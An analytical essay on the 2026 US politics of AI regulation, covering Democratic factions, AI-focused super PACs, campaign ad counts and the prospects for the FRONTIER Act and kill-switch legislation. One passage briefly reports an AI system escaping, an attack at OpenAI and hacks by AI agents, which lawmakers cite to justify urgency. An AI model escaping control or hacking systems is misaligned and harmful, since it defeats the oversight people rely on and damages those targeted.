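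Ron DeSantis offers Republicans another position, favouring rules to protect consumers from AI, as Axios noted in February. Stokel-Walker lists both him and Vance among potential candidates for 2028. If both run, the party may have the public argument about AI that its members in Congress have mostly avoided. The White House's side is already organizing. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, reported that the directors of Innovation Council Action, the group built to enforce Trump's AI agenda, include executives from David Sacks's investment firm and an apparent consultant who "oversees" Vance's relations with donors.

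### Democrats against one another

Democrats disagree about what the rules should be. Irwin and colleagues describe a progressive camp, led by Sanders, that wants moratoriums on data centres and protection for workers. Representatives Greg Casar and Sara Jacobs proposed a tax programme for that purpose in August. More business-friendly Democrats prefer agreements that require data centre developers to share the benefits with local residents, and would pace the development of advanced AI rather than ban it.

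Other Democrats want to start with measures that few people oppose. They would make California's and New York's disclosure rules federal law and restrict addictive features aimed at children. Another group has taken up the AI safety lobby's demands for independent audits of frontier models and limits on chip exports. Public First's agenda is closest to that group's, while Tomorrow Together's polling on utility bills and liability is more useful to the progressives.

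A legislator could support several of these ideas, since a data centre moratorium does not rule out model audits. Democrats will have difficulty deciding what to give up in negotiations with Republicans. Progressives might accept a weaker audit rule in exchange for worker protections, while safety advocates might accept preemption of state laws in exchange for strong audits. One party insider told Irwin and colleagues that "there is no plan" and described "various tribes warring in the dark."

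The likely presidential candidates have not settled the party lines on AI. Colvin reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California to speed up a law providing for independent oversight and kill switches. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania gave a speech on what his state was doing, and both said that states could not handle the risk alone. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia wanted an international treaty and inspectors sent into AI companies. All three acted within about a week in September, when Trump's dismissals made him an obvious opponent.

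The Democratic gains in November probably widened these divisions, because the winning candidates ran on very different platforms. El-Sayed won as a progressive in Michigan, while Adam Hamilton won a Senate seat in Kansas as a religious moderate. They belong to the same majority but have made no common promise about AI.

### Who campaigned against technology companies?

In September, Wilkins (2026) argued in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI* that neither party was willing to use the public's mistrust of AI companies. Six weeks later, Tech Oversight had found campaign messages in 136 races about holding technology companies accountable.

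That total covers both parties. Democratic campaigns or their allies used such messages in 125 of the races and Republicans in 28, so both sides must have used them in 17 and only Republicans in 11. Democrats used the theme in more than four times as many races, but Republicans who campaigned on it were not rare.

The method may exaggerate the difference. Tech Oversight searched broadcast captions and online advertising libraries. In the libraries, it prioritized candidates and groups such as End Citizens United and the League of Conservation Voters, which mostly support Democrats. The search also missed streaming television and some local stations. Tech Oversight cites estimates that campaigns spent $60 million on these messages.

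The search terms matter more for party lines on AI, because they included "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online" but not "artificial intelligence". An advertisement about police cameras could therefore count, while one about testing AI models might not. The 136 races show that Democrats increasingly campaigned against technology companies, but not that they agreed on frontier AI, and the party's disagreements since the election suggest they didn't.

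The search also went back only to July 2026, so Tech Oversight must have used a different search to find the two advertisements from 2020 to 2024 that it uses for comparison. The increase is so large that it is probably real, but its exact size is unreliable.

### What the groups can claim

The summer's AI incidents are a more likely cause of the new interest in Congress than campaign money. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, cited the escape of an AI system that week. Trahan said in Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) that the OpenAI attack could be the first in a series of escalating accidents. In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu attributed the bill's urgency to hacks by AI agents.

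Legislative work began before the incidents. Obernolte and Trahan had published their draft in June, and Moran had introduced a bill on incident reporting late that month. Advocacy groups had been lobbying for such measures for more than a year, and the changes to the FRONTIER Act suggest that their criticism had some effect. That criticism was ordinary lobbying over the text of a bill rather than election spending. Leading the Future supported Moran, one of the Republicans most active on frontier risk, so protection from Public First can't explain his willingness to act.

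Data centres did more than any super PAC to bring AI into local politics, and they turned voters of both parties against the industry. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails opposed ten candidates between them in the general election, far fewer than the 125 Democratic campaigns in Tech Oversight's count. The two groups may have encouraged some of those campaigns to copy their message, but most must have had other reasons for choosing it. Trump probably did more to make AI a partisan issue, by calling the warnings a hoax just as Democrats were looking for something to campaign on.

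The election gave Democrats majorities in both the House and Senate, so from January their leaders will decide which AI bills reach a vote. The groups cannot take much credit for that either, because the national swing explains the majorities.

The groups' most plausible contribution is making legislators feel safer, but this is harder to observe. None of the sponsors who explained their bills mentioned the groups' money, though they would have had little reason to.

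### Three plans for the next Congress

Public First wants both parties to champion AI regulation. With Republican leaders siding with the industry, Guardrails Alliance wants Democrats to take the lead. Leading the Future argues that AI legislation needs a broad coalition because it needs 60 votes in the Senate. In practice, that would mean rules that the industry's allies can accept.

Democrats need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, which favours the groups that seek those votes. Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the morning after the election, that Democrats might hold 56 seats and need only four Republicans. The seven seats they gained would bring them from 47 to 54, so they would need six. Hashim also expected defeated Republicans to become more willing to defy Trump. That may be true of some, but many of those still in the Senate represent safely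 Republican states and have more to fear from a primary opponent endorsed by Trump than from a Democrat.

If Trump vetoed the bill, 60 Senate votes would not be enough, because an override takes two thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats would then need 13 Republican senators and at least 29 House Republicans, even if they won the 261 House seats that Hashim considered their best possible result. No AI bill with real restrictions has had close to that many Republican supporters, although the moratorium vote showed that Republican senators will quickly abandon an unpopular position once it is certain to lose.

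Hashim nevertheless predicted that a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act would pass in early 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He thought Trump might sign it because Trump hates losing and AI companies were softening their opposition. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same result, expecting the threat of a veto to push Congress towards light regulation. Cato prefers that outcome, but Londono's prediction requires less to change than Hashim's, since Trump would only have to keep his current position.

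Democrats need Republican votes, but they may not have to compromise with the industry to get them, because Republicans such as Hawley are often more hostile to technology companies than moderate Democrats are. A deal with these Republicans might include strict protection for children and testing of dangerous models but leave out rules on algorithmic discrimination. The industry could dislike that deal as much as any Democratic bill. Leading the Future's argument for compromise is strongest for Republicans who also want one national standard, because they will want preemption in return for their votes.

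The Guardrails plan makes more sense for work that doesn't require a new law. Democratic-led committees can hold hearings, demand documents and question AI executives without Republican votes. Irwin and colleagues expect aggressive investigations of the recent hacking incidents and the White House's relations with AI companies. Investigating the White House would give Democrats material for the 2028 campaign but make Trump less inclined to sign their bills.

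The organizations' incentives differ. Tomorrow Together is preparing messages for the 2028 election, and an unsolved problem that voters blame on Republicans could be more useful to it than a bipartisan law. Public First would have more to show for its money if Congress passed a law. Democrats as a whole can't count on benefiting from deadlock. Irwin and colleagues expect voters to judge in 2028 whether politicians did anything about AI, and by then Democrats will have controlled Congress for nearly two years.

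### Brad Carson and the presidency

Carson may soon make Public First's bipartisan position harder to defend by running for president. On 13 November, Political Wire's *Leading AI Safety Advocate Likely to Run for President* (2026) relayed a Politico report that he was likely to run. Politico called him a "blue dog" (relatively conservative) Democrat and said that like-minded donor groups were urging him to run. On 1 December, Stokel-Walker did not include him among eight leading potential candidates.

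Carson would be unlikely to win. He left Congress two decades ago, and the Democratic left already distrusts his network because it helped Valerie Foushee and took money from Anthropic. But he could still influence the primary. If he took part in debates, Newsom, Ossoff and others would have to say whether they supported mandatory testing or preemption. Supporters of AI safety could reasonably think that worth a losing campaign.

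A presidential run by Carson would mainly hurt the network's Republican side. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC and founded the nonprofit that supplies nearly all of Defending Our Values' money. As a candidate, he would have to attack Republican policy for months, and opponents of the Republicans the network helped could say that a Democratic presidential candidate's organization had paid for the advertising. Phil Lyman made a weaker version of this attack in Utah, when Carson was only an obscure former congressman.

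Carson could reduce the problem by leaving all his posts before he announced. The ban on coordination would already require him to separate himself from a super PAC that wanted to support him. The network would still have to decide how to treat the other Democrats. Supporting Carson would mean opposing people who might become president and decide whether to sign an AI law, but if it stayed neutral, some of its donors might send their money to his campaign's supporters instead. Chris Stewart would have to ask Republicans to trust an organization whose co-founder was running to replace a Republican president.
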